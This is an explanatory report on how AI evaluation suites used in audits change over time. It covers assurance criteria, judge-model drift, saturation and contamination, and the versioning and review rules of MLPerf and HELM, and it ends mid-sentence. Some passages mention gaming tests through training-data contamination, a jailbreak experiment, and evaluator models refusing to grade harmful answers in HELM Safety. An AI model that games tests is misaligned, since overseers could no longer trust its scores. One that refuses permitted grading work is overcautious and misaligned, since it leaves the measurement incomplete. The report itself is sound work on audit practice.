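# How AI evaluation suites used in audits are versioned, retired and reproduced

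## What an audit needs from a test suite, and why AI test suites change

An AI evaluation suite is a set of questions or tasks for an AI system, together with the software that runs them and the rules that turn the answers into a score. Researchers use suites mainly to compare models. Auditors can use the same scores as evidence of whether a particular system meets a requirement, and customers, insurers or regulators may then rely on the result. But maintainers replace questions, repair software and publish new numbered versions, known as releases. A system that scored 80 on one release can score 70 or 90 on the next, even if the system itself has not changed.

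### Criteria and attestations

An audit criterion is the stated benchmark or requirement against which an auditor judges a system, such as correctly answering at least 90% of the questions in release 2 of a named suite. An attestation is an independent party's signed conclusion about whether a system met stated criteria. Both concern the system under test, which is the exact configuration the auditor evaluated, including its model, standing instructions, filters, tools and settings. If the developer later replaces a filter, the attestation does not cover the changed system.

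Audits can cover much more than test scores. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outsiders with access to confidential information examine whole companies to verify what the developers of the most capable systems claim about safety and security. They warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to state their assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. They mostly have in mind changes to the system and its use, but changes to the test should be treated the same way.

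Accountants already have detailed rules on what makes a criterion fit to support a signed conclusion. They are in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's (IAASB) general standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial information. The IAASB is not preparing a standard specific to AI. Its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) lists only information gathering on "other subject matter-specific assurance engagements". *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure around AI systems, would use the general standard to check whether a registered system conforms to its mandate. It separates these conformance engagements from certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI, because a certificate is evidence about the organisation's processes, while a conformance engagement examines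 how a particular system behaves. Test scores matter most directly to conformance engagements.

The IAASB uses "attestation engagement" for work in which someone other than the auditor measures the subject. For example, a developer runs a suite and publishes a score of 91%, and the auditor concludes whether that figure is free of material misstatement. If the auditor runs the suite, the work is a "direct engagement". Attestation in the wider sense of a signed conclusion covers both. The standard also distinguishes reasonable assurance, which ends in a positive opinion, from limited assurance, which ends in a statement that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest a material misstatement. Criteria that are unsuitable for one level of assurance are also unsuitable for the other, so an auditor cannot make up for a test that is no longer suitable by offering only limited assurance.

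Suitable criteria must have five characteristics. The standard predates today's AI tests, and the right-hand column below applies its definitions to them.

| Characteristic | What the standard requires | What it means for an AI test score |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The resulting information helps the intended users make decisions | A school arithmetic test tells a hospital little about a diagnostic assistant |
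| Completeness | The information omits nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions | An English-only safety test leaves a gap for a bank with Spanish-speaking customers |
| Reliability | Different practitioners, in similar circumstances, can measure reasonably consistently | Two auditors who run the same release on the same system get nearly the same score |
| Neutrality | The information is free from bias | No developer has had the questions in advance |
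| Understandability | The intended users can understand the information | Readers can tell what a grade of "3" means |

The criteria must also be available to the people who will use the report, so that they can understand how the auditor or the developer measured the system. Under the IAASB's rules, the criteria may be public, or may appear in the report or alongside the score. They may also be available only to the intended users, as the terms of a contract are, provided that the report alerts readers to the specific purpose. For AI tests, availability is hard to reconcile with protecting the criteria against gaming, which Brundage and colleagues also want, because a developer can train a model on any question it can read. Some maintainers therefore use hidden test sets, publishing the method but not the questions. This probably satisfies the availability rule, whose stated purpose is to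 let users understand the measurement, though the standard does not address test questions.

An auditor may also discover during an audit that a criterion is unsuitable, for example because the test questions were in the model's training data. The IAASB then requires the auditor to consider withdrawing, if the law allows it. An auditor who continues cannot issue a clean opinion and must instead give a qualified conclusion ("except for" the problem), give an adverse one, or refuse to conclude.

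### The parts that can change

A suite has six parts that maintainers or users can change: the items, the harness, the settings, the evaluator model, the aggregation rule and the pass mark. Citing a suite by name does not specify which version of any part was used.

Rewording a test item (a single question, prompt or task) can change the result. *The Wording Effect* (2026) describes a tool that generates variations of existing items, checks that they keep their meaning and compares the answers. Performance went both up and down. AI models did the checking and grading without human validation, so some of the measured drift may come from the graders.

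The harness is the software that sends items to the system under test and collects and scores its answers. It most affects results for agents, which are systems that work through a task in many steps using tools. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that one harness may repair or retry a malformed tool request that another rejects. A provider's content filter can also block a request before the model generates anything, and a harness that looks only at final answers may record this as a failure.

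Settings include the prompt format, length limits and the computing budget. According to *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, a model's responses can change substantially when the same question is presented in bullet points instead of paragraphs, or with numbered instead of lettered options. With agents, a tighter memory limit can cut off an observation the system needs ten steps later, turning a success into a failure.

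Many suites now rely on an evaluator model, an AI model that judges whether another system's answer is correct or acceptable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence on what happens when someone replaces that model. Zhang and Yang had adjacent versions of three open models score the same frozen pool of machine-learning research proposals, so that only the judge changed. When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1, 93% of the scores landed on a single value, even though the new model still wrote a specific rationale for each proposal, and the set of proposals ranked in the top 30% changed by 59%. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 looked stricter than Gemma 3 on specially constructed proposals, but the difference on the wider pool was small enough to be chance. Three transitions are too few to establish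 a general trend, but they refute the common assumption that a newer judge is always harsher.

A newer judge is not reliably more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive sizes of one model family and successive releases of another on four datasets. Only one step, from a very small model to a slightly larger one, brought a robust gain. The judge's instructions matter too. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulated a silent change of scoring policy by keeping the same judge and adding instructions to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower score when undecided. An audit file that recorded only the judge's name and version would not show that change.

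The aggregation rule combines results on individual items into one score. Suppose a suite has 900 general questions and 100 medical ones, and a system answers 855 of the general questions and 60 of the medical ones correctly. Pooling all the questions gives a score of 91.5%, while averaging the two category scores, 95% and 60%, gives 77.5%. Both figures are correct, but if a maintainer switches from pooling to averaging, the system's score falls by 14 points even though its answers are the same.

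Unlike changes to other parts of the suite, moving the pass mark changes the verdict without changing the score. A system that scores 82% passes if the mark is 80% and fails if it is 85%. Even if the mark stays at 80%, it becomes easier to reach when the judge grades more leniently.

### Why maintainers have to revise

Some revisions simply repair faults. Saturation and contamination would force changes even to a suite that had no faults when it was released.

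A test is saturated when systems score so near its ceiling that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a test saturated only when the top models' scores are statistically alike and approach the highest level the test seems to allow. If the top models score alike but well below that level, the paper calls it stagnation, which better models may later end.

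They turn this into an index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is near 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and near 0 when it is large. By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used language-model tests showed high or very high saturation. Saturation was only modestly more common among older tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that draws on the same study, gives a rate of 54.5% for tests older than five years and 42.9% for those younger than two.

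The count of 29 depends on a debatable choice. Akhtar and colleagues compute the standard error as if each test had only the square root of its number of items, so that a few enormous tests do not dominate. For a test of 10,000 items with leaders at 92% and 90%, this gives an index of about 0.78, in the "high" band. With all 10,000 items in the formula, the same two-point gap is almost five standard errors wide and the index is practically zero. When they used the full item counts across their sample, the ordering of the tests barely changed, but only 18% of the tests stayed in the same band. They also found that private test sets seemed to do little to delay saturation, but this finding needs similar care because only four of the 60 tests were private.

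Saturation matters less to an auditor with a fixed pass mark than to a researcher who wants a ranking. If the requirement is 90% and every leading system scores 93%, the auditor can truthfully report that they all passed, but a buyer learns very little from that. Published results also become scarce. Several models now score above 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across dozens of subjects, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU score reported for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The developers may have had reasons other than saturation for omitting the scores, such as cost or positioning. A maintainer who wants the test to distinguish between leading systems again has to add harder items.

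Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes. Training sets may include the test's own files, or blog posts and worked solutions that discuss its questions. Fine-tuning data may imitate the test, or someone may include the items on purpose to raise a score. Paraphrases and translations also count, so a search for exact copies will not find everything. Contamination gets worse over time as people copy new tests across repositories and forums. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) argues that even tests behind access controls can leak indirectly, for instance when one model is trained on another's output.

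*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment that shows how much this contamination can distort a score. Researchers trained one copy of a small model on 15,000 clean examples, and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six complete tests. The average score on those six tests was 42.47% for the first copy and 53.27% for the second. The score rose from 21.67% to 40% on one mathematics competition but did not change on another. The contamination was deliberately heavy, so the figures show what it can do but are little guide to how much it affects ordinary models.

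For ordinary models, contamination affects rankings less than absolute scores. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) calibrated a measure of contamination on models with known exposure, applied it to 47 public models and found the inflation largely uniform. Rankings change little when all scores rise by a similar amount, but the inflation should still worry auditors, because a system that would score 76% without contamination can clear an 80% pass mark on leaked questions.

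Contamination also makes test suites saturate sooner, because memorised answers push scores towards the ceiling. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions leak first, so most of the remaining information comes from a few hard questions that have not leaked. Maintainers have to replace leaked questions because more precise statistics cannot fix them.

### A reproducible score that cannot be compared

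Reproducibility means getting the same result, within stated error, by repeating the same test on the same system. Comparability means that two scores can be used together to support a claim about the systems. Reproducibility does not guarantee comparability, though people often assume it does.

Suppose an assistant answered 780 of 1,000 questions correctly last year, for a score of 78%. The maintainers then learned that 200 of the questions had leaked, and replaced them with new ones. The assistant had answered 190 of the leaked questions correctly and 590 of the other 800. This year it again gets 590 of those 800 right, plus 120 of the new questions, for a score of 71%. Three auditors repeat the test and all get 71%, so the result is reproducible. But a reader who compares it with last year's 78% will conclude that the assistant got worse, even though its score on the 800 shared questions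 did not change. Linking methods use results on shared questions to place scores from two releases on one scale, but the headline scores alone do not include those results.

A changed judge is harder to deal with than changed questions. If the new judge scores every answer higher by the same amount, subtracting that amount makes the scores comparable again. If it reverses the order of some answers, then, as Zhang and Yang explain, no formula applied to the old scores can recover the new ones, because two answers with the same old score may now have different new ones. The collapsed Mistral judge is the extreme case, since it gives nearly everything the same mark, which makes its scores easy to reproduce but nearly useless.

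Zhu and colleagues allow direct comparison of two scores only when both are used to answer the same question about the same kind of system under compatible conditions. They observe that anyone who adds a score from a revised test to an older ranking is assuming that the revision affected every system equally. In the example above, a rival system that had never seen the leaked questions would have lost much less than seven points.

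Freezing the suite would prevent these changes but reduce its validity, the degree to which evidence supports the meaning people attach to a score. *Validity* gives the example of a coding test whose results barely vary between runs and which passes every internal check. Its questions came from a popular tutorial site, and the top-scoring models are the ones that trained on that site. The scores are repeatable, but they don't show that these models can code. The chapter describes the same danger with safety tests that regulators adopt, where developers optimise for the known items and don't address the underlying risks.

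A fixed suite keeps its scores comparable, in the sense that each one counts correct answers to the same questions under the same rules, but the scores become a weaker measure of the ability or safety that the auditor cares about. Revising the suite makes it a better measure again, but the new scores are no longer on the same scale as last year's. In the terms of ISAE 3000, freezing a suite favours reliability, while revising it favours relevance and neutrality. The standard does not list comparability over time among its five characteristics and treats it as a matter of disclosure. The report may mention changes in the measurement methods, and changes in circumstances that affect comparability from one period to the next. From such a note, a reader of the assistant's report would learn that 78% and 71% came from different tests, but not whether the assistant had become any worse.

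## How MLPerf decides which results may be compared

MLPerf is a family of tests that measure how fast hardware and software can train or run AI models. The tests change about twice a year. Chipmakers such as NVIDIA, AMD and Intel advertise with the results, so they have a motive to compare new scores with old ones when the comparison favors them. MLCommons, the industry consortium that owns MLPerf, therefore decides which versions of a test are compatible and forbids comparing results from incompatible versions.

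### Speed at a required accuracy

MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model to a target quality. MLPerf Inference measures how fast a system processes requests using a trained model. Each suite contains several tests, which MLPerf calls benchmarks. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, each benchmark has its own dataset and quality target.

The quality target matters because engineers can easily speed up a model by making it less accurate, such as by doing its arithmetic with fewer digits. In 2024, MLPerf's submission rules required some inference entries to reach 99% of the target accuracy and others 99.9%. If the target is 80 points, an entry in the 99% class needs at least 79.2. A system that scores 85 gets no credit for the extra points, because only speed counts once a system is accurate enough.

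The inference harness is a standard load generator that sends requests in one of several patterns, called scenarios. In the offline scenario, the system processes a large batch at its own pace, while the server scenario simulates users whose requests arrive over time. The same machine can do well in one and poorly in the other.

MLCommons aims for two rounds of each suite a year. In 2026 it published Inference v6.0 on 1 April and v6.1 on 16 September, according to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). MLCommons (2026) announced Training v6.0 on 16 June, and the Training v6.1 results followed on 16 November, the date of Koparkar's *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (2026). The version number identifies the round, and a benchmark can stay unchanged for several rounds, so two results with different version numbers may come from the same test.

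### Comparing and citing results

MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* sets the rules for comparing results. Two results may be compared only if they come from the same benchmark and scenario, and from compatible versions. MLCommons publishes a table that classes versions as either compatible or incompatible, and there is no formula for converting a score from one version to another. The guidelines also forbid comparing MLPerf results with results from outside MLPerf.

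Anyone who publishes a result must name the submitting organisation, the benchmark and its version, and the system under test. A footnote must add the division, the scenario (if any), the date and source of retrieval, and a result number made up of the version, the entry and the benchmark. For example, NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* supports a claim that one system became up to 2.7 times faster in a single round by citing entries 5.1-0072 and 6.0-0082 in the Closed division, retrieved on 1 April 2026. A reader can use those numbers to look up the two configurations and their code. The retrieval date is useful because MLCommons sometimes modifies or invalidates results after publication and records this in a change log, according to its *MLPerf Inference*. An auditor who relies on an MLPerf figure should check that log on the day of signing.

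In MLPerf's Closed division, everyone must use the same model as MLCommons's reference version, so the results compare hardware and software on equal work. The Open division allows a different or retrained model and, according to the *Submission Guidelines*, has no accuracy constraint. A company that compares an Open result with a Closed one must say why the Open result would not have qualified for the Closed division. In April 2026 AMD entered its text-to-video result in the Open division. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*, this formally limits how far the result can be compared with NVIDIA's.

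A verified result has passed MLCommons's review. Only members and approved test partners can submit results for review. Others can run the tests and publish their results, but they must put "unverified" next to every score and say in a footnote that MLCommons has not verified it. If they compare an unverified result with a verified one, they must also warn that the unverified result may have used different methods. AMD, for example, cited a result obtained after the v6.0 deadline, at 108% of the speed of NVIDIA's B200 chip, and noted that MLCommons had not verified it.

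Anyone can report a breach. MLCommons first asks the offender to remedy it, and the offender must take down the material within three business days of the notice. MLCommons can also demand corrections, publish a statement about the violation or bar the company from future rounds. For repeated breaches, it can permanently mark the company's results as non-compliant. These sanctions work because chipmakers want to keep using the MLPerf name. MLCommons would have much less leverage over a developer that did not want to take part again.

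Compatible results can still make a poor comparison. In v6.0, NVIDIA highlighted a 288-chip system, while AMD emphasized eight-chip machines. The guidelines require companies to disclose any difference in chip count, but the reader has to judge what it means. Dividing NVIDIA's 2,494,310 tokens (word fragments) per second on one test by its 288 chips gives about 8,700 per chip, but MLCommons does not let anyone present derived figures like this as official.

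### How a benchmark enters or leaves

Each suite's working group starts planning about half a year before a round. It first decides how many benchmarks it can support (its "carrying capacity" in the rules). Members then propose subject areas to add or remove. The group tries to reach consensus in one or two meetings and votes if it cannot.

| Weeks before submission | What happens |
|---|---|
| 28 | The working group sets its carrying capacity |
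| 26 | It settles which subject areas to add or remove and coordinates with the other groups |
| 24 | One person takes charge of each addition, task forces draft the benchmark and an advisory board forms |
| 20 | The advisory board signs off and the group freezes the model |
| 16 | The benchmark code is complete, and only bug fixes may follow |
| 4 | Bug fixes stop and the code is final |
| 0 | Companies submit their results |

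Groups can change these dates but cannot skip steps. The inference group freezes the model 14 weeks before submission and the code 9 weeks before. Since rounds are about six months apart, work on one round has to begin before the previous one ends.

Adding a benchmark takes more agreement than removing one. A new benchmark needs approval from its advisory board and then formal acceptance by the working group, while a removal needs only the working group's decision. The groups try to recruit advisory board members from outside the competing companies. The rules don't specify when a benchmark should be retired, so members can propose removing one because it is outdated or because they would rather work on something else than support it.

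Sometimes a new benchmark replaces an old one. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AI Inference v5.0 Benchmark Results* (2025), which covers a training round despite its title, reports that a test based on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B replaced one based on GPT-3. Both tests time the training of a large language model, but their times cannot be compared with each other, so the series of GPT-3 results ended with the replacement.

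### Checking a preview on a retired benchmark

MLPerf also sorts results by whether customers can get the system. An Available system is on sale or for rent. A Preview system is one its maker promises will be available soon. A third category covers research and internal systems.

A company that submits a Preview result must submit the same system as Available by the next round, or by the first round after 140 days if that is later. The system must then perform at least as well, allowing for noise, or MLCommons marks the Preview result invalid. To make this comparison possible, every Preview submission must include at least one benchmark that will remain compatible in the later round.

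That plan occasionally fails. For example, a chipmaker might preview a chip in spring on a single benchmark that the working group drops by autumn. The company may then run the retired benchmark anyway and give the result to the working group during the review period. The group uses the result to decide whether the spring claim was true, but does not add it to the results table. A retired benchmark can therefore still provide evidence for an old claim, as long as someone keeps its code and data in a state that others can run.

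### Peer review and replication

Competitors check one another's submissions in the weeks before publication. Each submitter must review at least one other submission, and the organisers pair companies with similar numbers of results. A reviewer who finds a breach files an objection citing the rule and the lines of code that break it. The review committee can then require a fix, move the entry to the Open division or ask the company to withdraw it. It may waive an error that changes performance by less than 2% in total, on the understanding that the company will correct it next time.

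If discussion does not settle a dispute, each submitting organisation has one vote, even on matters that affect its own entry. Officials who have not submitted anything vote only to break ties, and if none of them can break the tie, a random number generator decides. The rules justify this "balance of interests" as a practical response to having competitors on the committee. Submitters can vote by a two-thirds majority to depart from the rules or to exclude an entry they consider deceptive. Their deliberations are confidential and set no precedent.

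Submitters must also run automated compliance tests on Closed entries. These tests cover only part of the rules, and the submitter must explain any problem they indicate. The 2024 rules required three tests for an old image-recognition benchmark, one for a benchmark based on the language model Llama 2 70B, and none for the benchmark based on the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. There is also an audit for inference. Jiang's *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines*, last updated in 2022, lets the auditor examine anything suspicious or interesting beyond the listed checks.

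The replication rules require a submission to include enough source code to reproduce its result and to identify any other software that would make a substantial difference. For an Available system, outsiders must be able to obtain that software, so the company can cite an exact version of public code or a released program. Preview and research systems may depend on private software, which the company identifies with something like a checksum, a short string calculated from a file's contents that changes if the file does. A later reviewer can use the checksum to confirm that a file is the original, but still needs a copy of the file to run the software.

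For v6.0, AMD published step-by-step instructions for repeating its submission and noted that results depend on the system used. Nine of its partners submitted results on AMD hardware, and The Decoder reports that their scores were within 4% of AMD's own. This is encouraging evidence that other organisations can reproduce AMD's results, though the partners sell AMD's chips and so have an interest in the scores.

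### What Inference v6.0 kept and what it replaced

Five of the eleven data-centre tests in Inference v6.0 were new or updated. *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (Kanter, 2026) lists four new ones, based on OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-120B, a recommendation system, a model that handles both images and text, and a text-to-video generator. The fifth, based on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, had entered the suite only in the previous round (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results*, 2025). In v6.0 it gained an interactive scenario with a minimum response speed five times higher. The round also added an object-detection test for small devices. The 2024 rules limit a group to two additions per round, so by 2026 the limit had either changed or was not being followed.

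DeepSeek-R1 shows why the rules refer to scenarios as well as benchmarks. NVIDIA's results for the model were 2,494,310 tokens per second in the offline scenario and 250,634 in the interactive one. The offline figure has a predecessor in v5.1, but the interactive figure is the first in its series. Comparing the interactive figure with an older offline one could easily make it look as if performance had collapsed.

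Buyers could still compare results with those from v5.1 on tests and scenarios that had not changed. NVIDIA's 2.7-fold gain was on DeepSeek-R1 in the server scenario, with better software on the same hardware. On the older Llama 3.1 405B, NVIDIA's server performance rose by 50%. Kanter reports gains of 50% for some systems on Llama 2 70B, the most popular test.

The next round, v6.1, added a test that times a whole document-search and question-answering pipeline, and another for coding agents on small machines. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* claims software gains of up to 1.6 times over v6.0. Multiplying this by the earlier 2.7 would not give a valid figure for the year, because both are maximums and may come from different tests. MLCommons also began allowing speculative decoding, which predicts several tokens at once and then checks them, on two existing interactive tests. Part of any gain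 on those two tests could therefore come from the rule change, even though the model and data had not changed.

Few tests remain in the suite over longer periods. The 2024 rules list nine training benchmarks, and only two of them, a recommendation test and the fine-tuning of Llama 2 70B, are among the seven in NVIDIA's table for Training v6.0. The missing tests include GPT-3 and those based on older language, image-recognition and medical-imaging models. Turnover in inference looks similar. The 2024 rules list compliance tests for nine inference models, and only two of those models, Llama 2 70B and the second version of the recommendation model DLRM, appear in NVIDIA's current description of the suite. That description is incomplete, though, because it also omits the object-detection test introduced in v6.0, so some of the other seven models may still be in use on small devices.

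Even when a test stays in the suite, comparing results between rounds requires similar systems in both. In its announcement of Training v5.0, MLCommons (2025) compared eight-processor systems with those in v4.1, published six months earlier, and found the newer ones 2.28 times faster on the image generator Stable Diffusion. For 64-processor systems on an object-detection test, it had to use v3.1 for comparison, the most recent round with systems of comparable size.

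### How far this suits a safety audit

MLPerf can publish its questions because submitters gain very little from memorised answers. The DeepSeek-R1 test uses questions from AIME, MATH500, GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench, which are public tests of knowledge, reasoning or coding. If DeepSeek-R1's training data included some of those questions, every Closed submitter benefits equally, because they all run the same model and their scores differ only in speed.

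A safety audit scores the model's own answers. If a maintainer published frozen safety prompts 14 or 20 weeks before the audit, developers would have months to train on them. So AILuminate, the safety test that MLCommons also runs, cannot use MLPerf's timetable unchanged and has its own way of replacing prompts.

Because MLPerf's workloads are fixed and public, submitters can tune their software to the test, and Digital Matters warns buyers that a rented machine with stock settings won't match the published speed. MLCommons limits this tuning a little by releasing the random seeds for the load generator only about a week before submission. A safety auditor could similarly draw a fresh sample of prompts shortly before each test.

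The voting system would be riskier to borrow for safety tests. It depends on rivalry between chipmakers, who have a reason to read each other's code closely because they lose sales if a competitor cheats. With a safety pass mark, all the developers can pass at once, and they may all prefer an easier test. Rivalry would still help where customers choose the safest product, because competitors would want to expose an inflated score. It would do much less to stop the industry from voting to retire a test that every developer finds embarrassing.

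Voting has drawbacks in MLPerf too. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference*, the inference group's two chairs work for AMD and Dell, which both submit results. NVIDIA employees chaired or co-chaired the task forces behind three of the four new data-centre tests in v6.0, and NVIDIA was the only company to submit results on all the new models and scenarios. The company with the most engineers to spare may be best able both to build new tests and to enter them, so this isn't evidence of rigging. But outsiders cannot check how the committee weighed objections, because its deliberations are secret.

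MLCommons's "verified" label is weaker than an attestation, which requires an independent party. MLCommons also disclaims any warranty for the results. Review becomes more independent after publication, when any member can challenge a result. A committee of MLPerf chairs screens the objection and, if it has merit, appoints an investigator with no conflict of interest.

The compatibility table and the result numbers would transfer to safety testing much more easily than the voting. A maintainer of a safety suite could publish a list of which releases are comparable, and give each result a number that readers can use to look up the exact configuration and harness. Such a list would have shown readers that they could not compare the assistant's score of 78% one year with its 71% the next. To find out whether the assistant had become worse, an auditor could run the retired release again, as MLPerf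 does with an orphaned Preview result. That would work only if the assistant had not been trained on the leaked questions in the meantime.

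## How HELM published fixed releases and then stopped adding evaluations

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a family of test suites from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). CRFM ran the tests itself on other organisations' models, whereas in MLPerf companies test their own machines and check one another's entries. It published the scores on leaderboards, along with the prompts and the models' answers. CRFM issued numbered versions from 2022 to 2025 and stopped adding evaluations on 1 June 2026. The leaderboards are still online, so an audit plan can name one as a criterion, but under CRFM's current policy no newer system will get an official score.

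### From one large suite to several smaller ones

CRFM published the first suite in November 2022, when developers mostly chose their own tests. According to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, a secondary reference page, the average prominent model had results for 17.9% of CRFM's 16 core scenarios. (In HELM, a scenario is a task with its own items, such as answering questions about film scripts.) CRFM raised that figure to 96% by running 30 models itself. It also controlled how it prompted them because, according to Stanford HAI's *Language Models Are Changing AI*, it aimed to evaluate the language model and not a system built for one scenario.

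The suite had 42 scenarios. On the core ones, CRFM measured up to seven things: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. This took about 17 million queries, $38,000 in fees to model providers and 19,500 hours of GPU time, which was too much to repeat for every new model.

In December 2023, Liang, Mai and colleagues introduced a cheaper suite in *HELM Lite* and renamed the original HELM Classic. Classic ran each test with three random seeds, which determined the solved examples at the start of each prompt, while Lite used one. Liang and colleagues accepted that individual results would vary more but hoped that the totals would stay stable. They also dropped Classic's perturbation tests, which altered questions, for instance by adding typos or changing names, to see whether the answers got worse.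 They did so because the resulting robustness and fairness scores had closely followed accuracy. That is a good reason to leave a test out of a ranking but a weaker one for leaving it out of an audit, since the audited system may be an exception. The original study had found models that lost a lot of accuracy after small changes to the input.

HELM also dropped calibration and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text, because both require the probabilities that a model assigns to words, and many newer models no longer exposed these to outside users. It also cut a document-search scenario that was very expensive to run. The savings made room for medicine, law and translation, and each scenario was limited to 1,000 items.

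Lite covered only capabilities. In November 2024, *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, combined five existing safety tests and ran them on 24 models. The tests cover violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. The team wanted a standard set because developers were reporting results on narrow and differing selections of tests. Four of the five tests need an evaluator model, and HELM Safety averages the marks of two, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Other candidates refused to grade more often. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded one weak model's answers to harmful requests, it produced a usable mark for only 73% of them, mostly because it refused to grade harmful text, so the missing marks were mostly for the answers the tests most need to catch.

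Kaiyom and colleagues state that HELM Safety cannot be used to designate a model as safe. The top models' scores were already high enough to suggest saturation. When the team added automatically generated jailbreak text to the prompts of one test, scores fell by an average of 25.9%.

HELM Capabilities followed the next March, with five scenarios covering general knowledge, scientific reasoning, instruction following, dialogue and olympiad-level mathematics. Stanford CRFM (2025) chose them partly because leading models had not saturated them, and also considered how recent, clear and widely used they were. None of Lite's scenarios carried over unchanged. Law, medicine and translation no longer had scenarios of their own, so an auditor who had used Lite for its legal questions could not simply switch to HELM Capabilities.

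The table gives the last release of each suite as of July 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru.

| Suite | Introduced | Last release | Contents | Headline number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | November 2022 | v0.4.0, 17 November 2023 | 42 scenarios, up to seven kinds of measurement | Mean win rate |
| Lite | December 2023 | v1.13.0, 10 January 2025 | 10 capability scenarios | Mean win rate |
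| Safety | November 2024 | v1.17.0, 24 November 2025 | 5 safety tests | Mean score |
| Capabilities | March 2025 | v1.15.0, 24 November 2025 | 5 newer capability scenarios | Mean score |

### A win rate depends on the other models

HELM's scenarios use different metrics, so Liang and colleagues doubted that averaging scores across them would mean much. They instead ranked models by mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on each scenario, averaged across scenarios.

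Suppose model A scores 80 on one scenario, B scores 70 and C scores 60. B beats C but not A, so its win rate is one half. CRFM then adds model D, which scores 65. B now beats two of the three other models, so its win rate rises to two thirds even though its score hasn't changed. If D had scored 75, B's win rate would have fallen to one third.

With more than one scenario, adding a new model can determine which of two older models ranks higher. If model A scores 80 and 60 on two scenarios, B scores 70 and 65, and C scores 60 and 50, then A and B tie with mean win rates of 75%. Adding a model that scores 75 and 40 puts A ahead of B by 83% to 67%, while adding one that scores 40 and 62 puts B ahead by the same margin.

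Liang and colleagues acknowledged that a mean win rate only has meaning relative to the models being compared. This makes it a bad pass mark, since the same system could fail in March and pass in June because the maintainer had added some weak models in between.

HELM's win rate calculation also had a mistake in how it handled ties. Version 0.5.4 of the software corrected it in 2024, according to the copy of the release notes in Safety CLI's *Crfm-helm* (2024). The one-line entry doesn't state the old rule or the new one, but the choice of rule can change a model's win rate. If model A scores 80 and models B and C both score 70, B's win rate is zero if a tie counts as a loss, a quarter if it counts as half a win, and a half if it counts as a full win. An auditor who relies on an old win rate should find out which version of the software calculated it.

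HELM Capabilities uses the mean score, as HELM Safety already did. CRFM said it abandoned win rates because they depend on which models are in the comparison and because a tiny difference in scores can reverse a rank. On the first Capabilities leaderboard, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a mean score of 0.679 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 0.674. A win rate would count a gap that small on any one scenario as a full win.

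To calculate the mean, CRFM puts every scenario on a scale from 0 to 1. Dialogue scores, for example, run from 1 to 10, so a 1 becomes 0 and a 10 becomes 1. The older objection to averaging unlike metrics still applies, and Gemini came first largely because of its mathematics score. But a system's mean score does not change when another model is added to the leaderboard, so auditors can at least use it to set a pass mark.

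### Package, leaderboard and run configuration

A HELM result depends on the software package, the leaderboard and the run configuration, which are versioned separately. The software package, crfm-helm, is HELM's harness. Its last version before maintenance mode was v0.5.16, dated 30 April 2026. The leaderboard is the published set of results, such as Capabilities v1.15.0. The run configuration is a file that lists which scenarios to run and with what prompt settings. Some configuration files have a date or version in their names, such as run_entries_lite_20240424.conf, while others have neither.

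A new version of a leaderboard may not add any questions. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of helm*, another copy of the release notes, lists added results for three models as the only change in version 1.3.0 of HELM's MMLU leaderboard. Since package version 0.5.3, CRFM has kept a separate change log for the leaderboards, so an auditor now has to read both that log and the package's.

Changing the version of the HELM package can change a score even if the run configuration stays the same. Chat models are designed for prompts that follow a template, a set of markers that show who is speaking. Before v0.5.6, HELM did not apply a template when it ran models from the hosting site Hugging Face. Version 0.5.6 applied one automatically but by default left out the marker that opens the model's reply, which v0.5.7 added. The same chat model run with the same configuration under v0.5.5, v0.5.6 and v0.5.7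 could therefore have received three different prompts.

The questions could change too. Many scenarios download their items from Hugging Face, and the maintainers did not tie many of those downloads to an exact revision of the dataset until v0.5.5. Before then, if a dataset's owner edited a question, the next HELM run could have used the new wording without any change in HELM's version numbers. A leaderboard's version number alone therefore does not identify a fixed set of items, harness and scoring rules.

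### Rerunning an old leaderboard

Stanford CRFM's *Reproducing Leaderboards* gives the procedure. To rerun HELM Safety on a model, for example, an auditor would:

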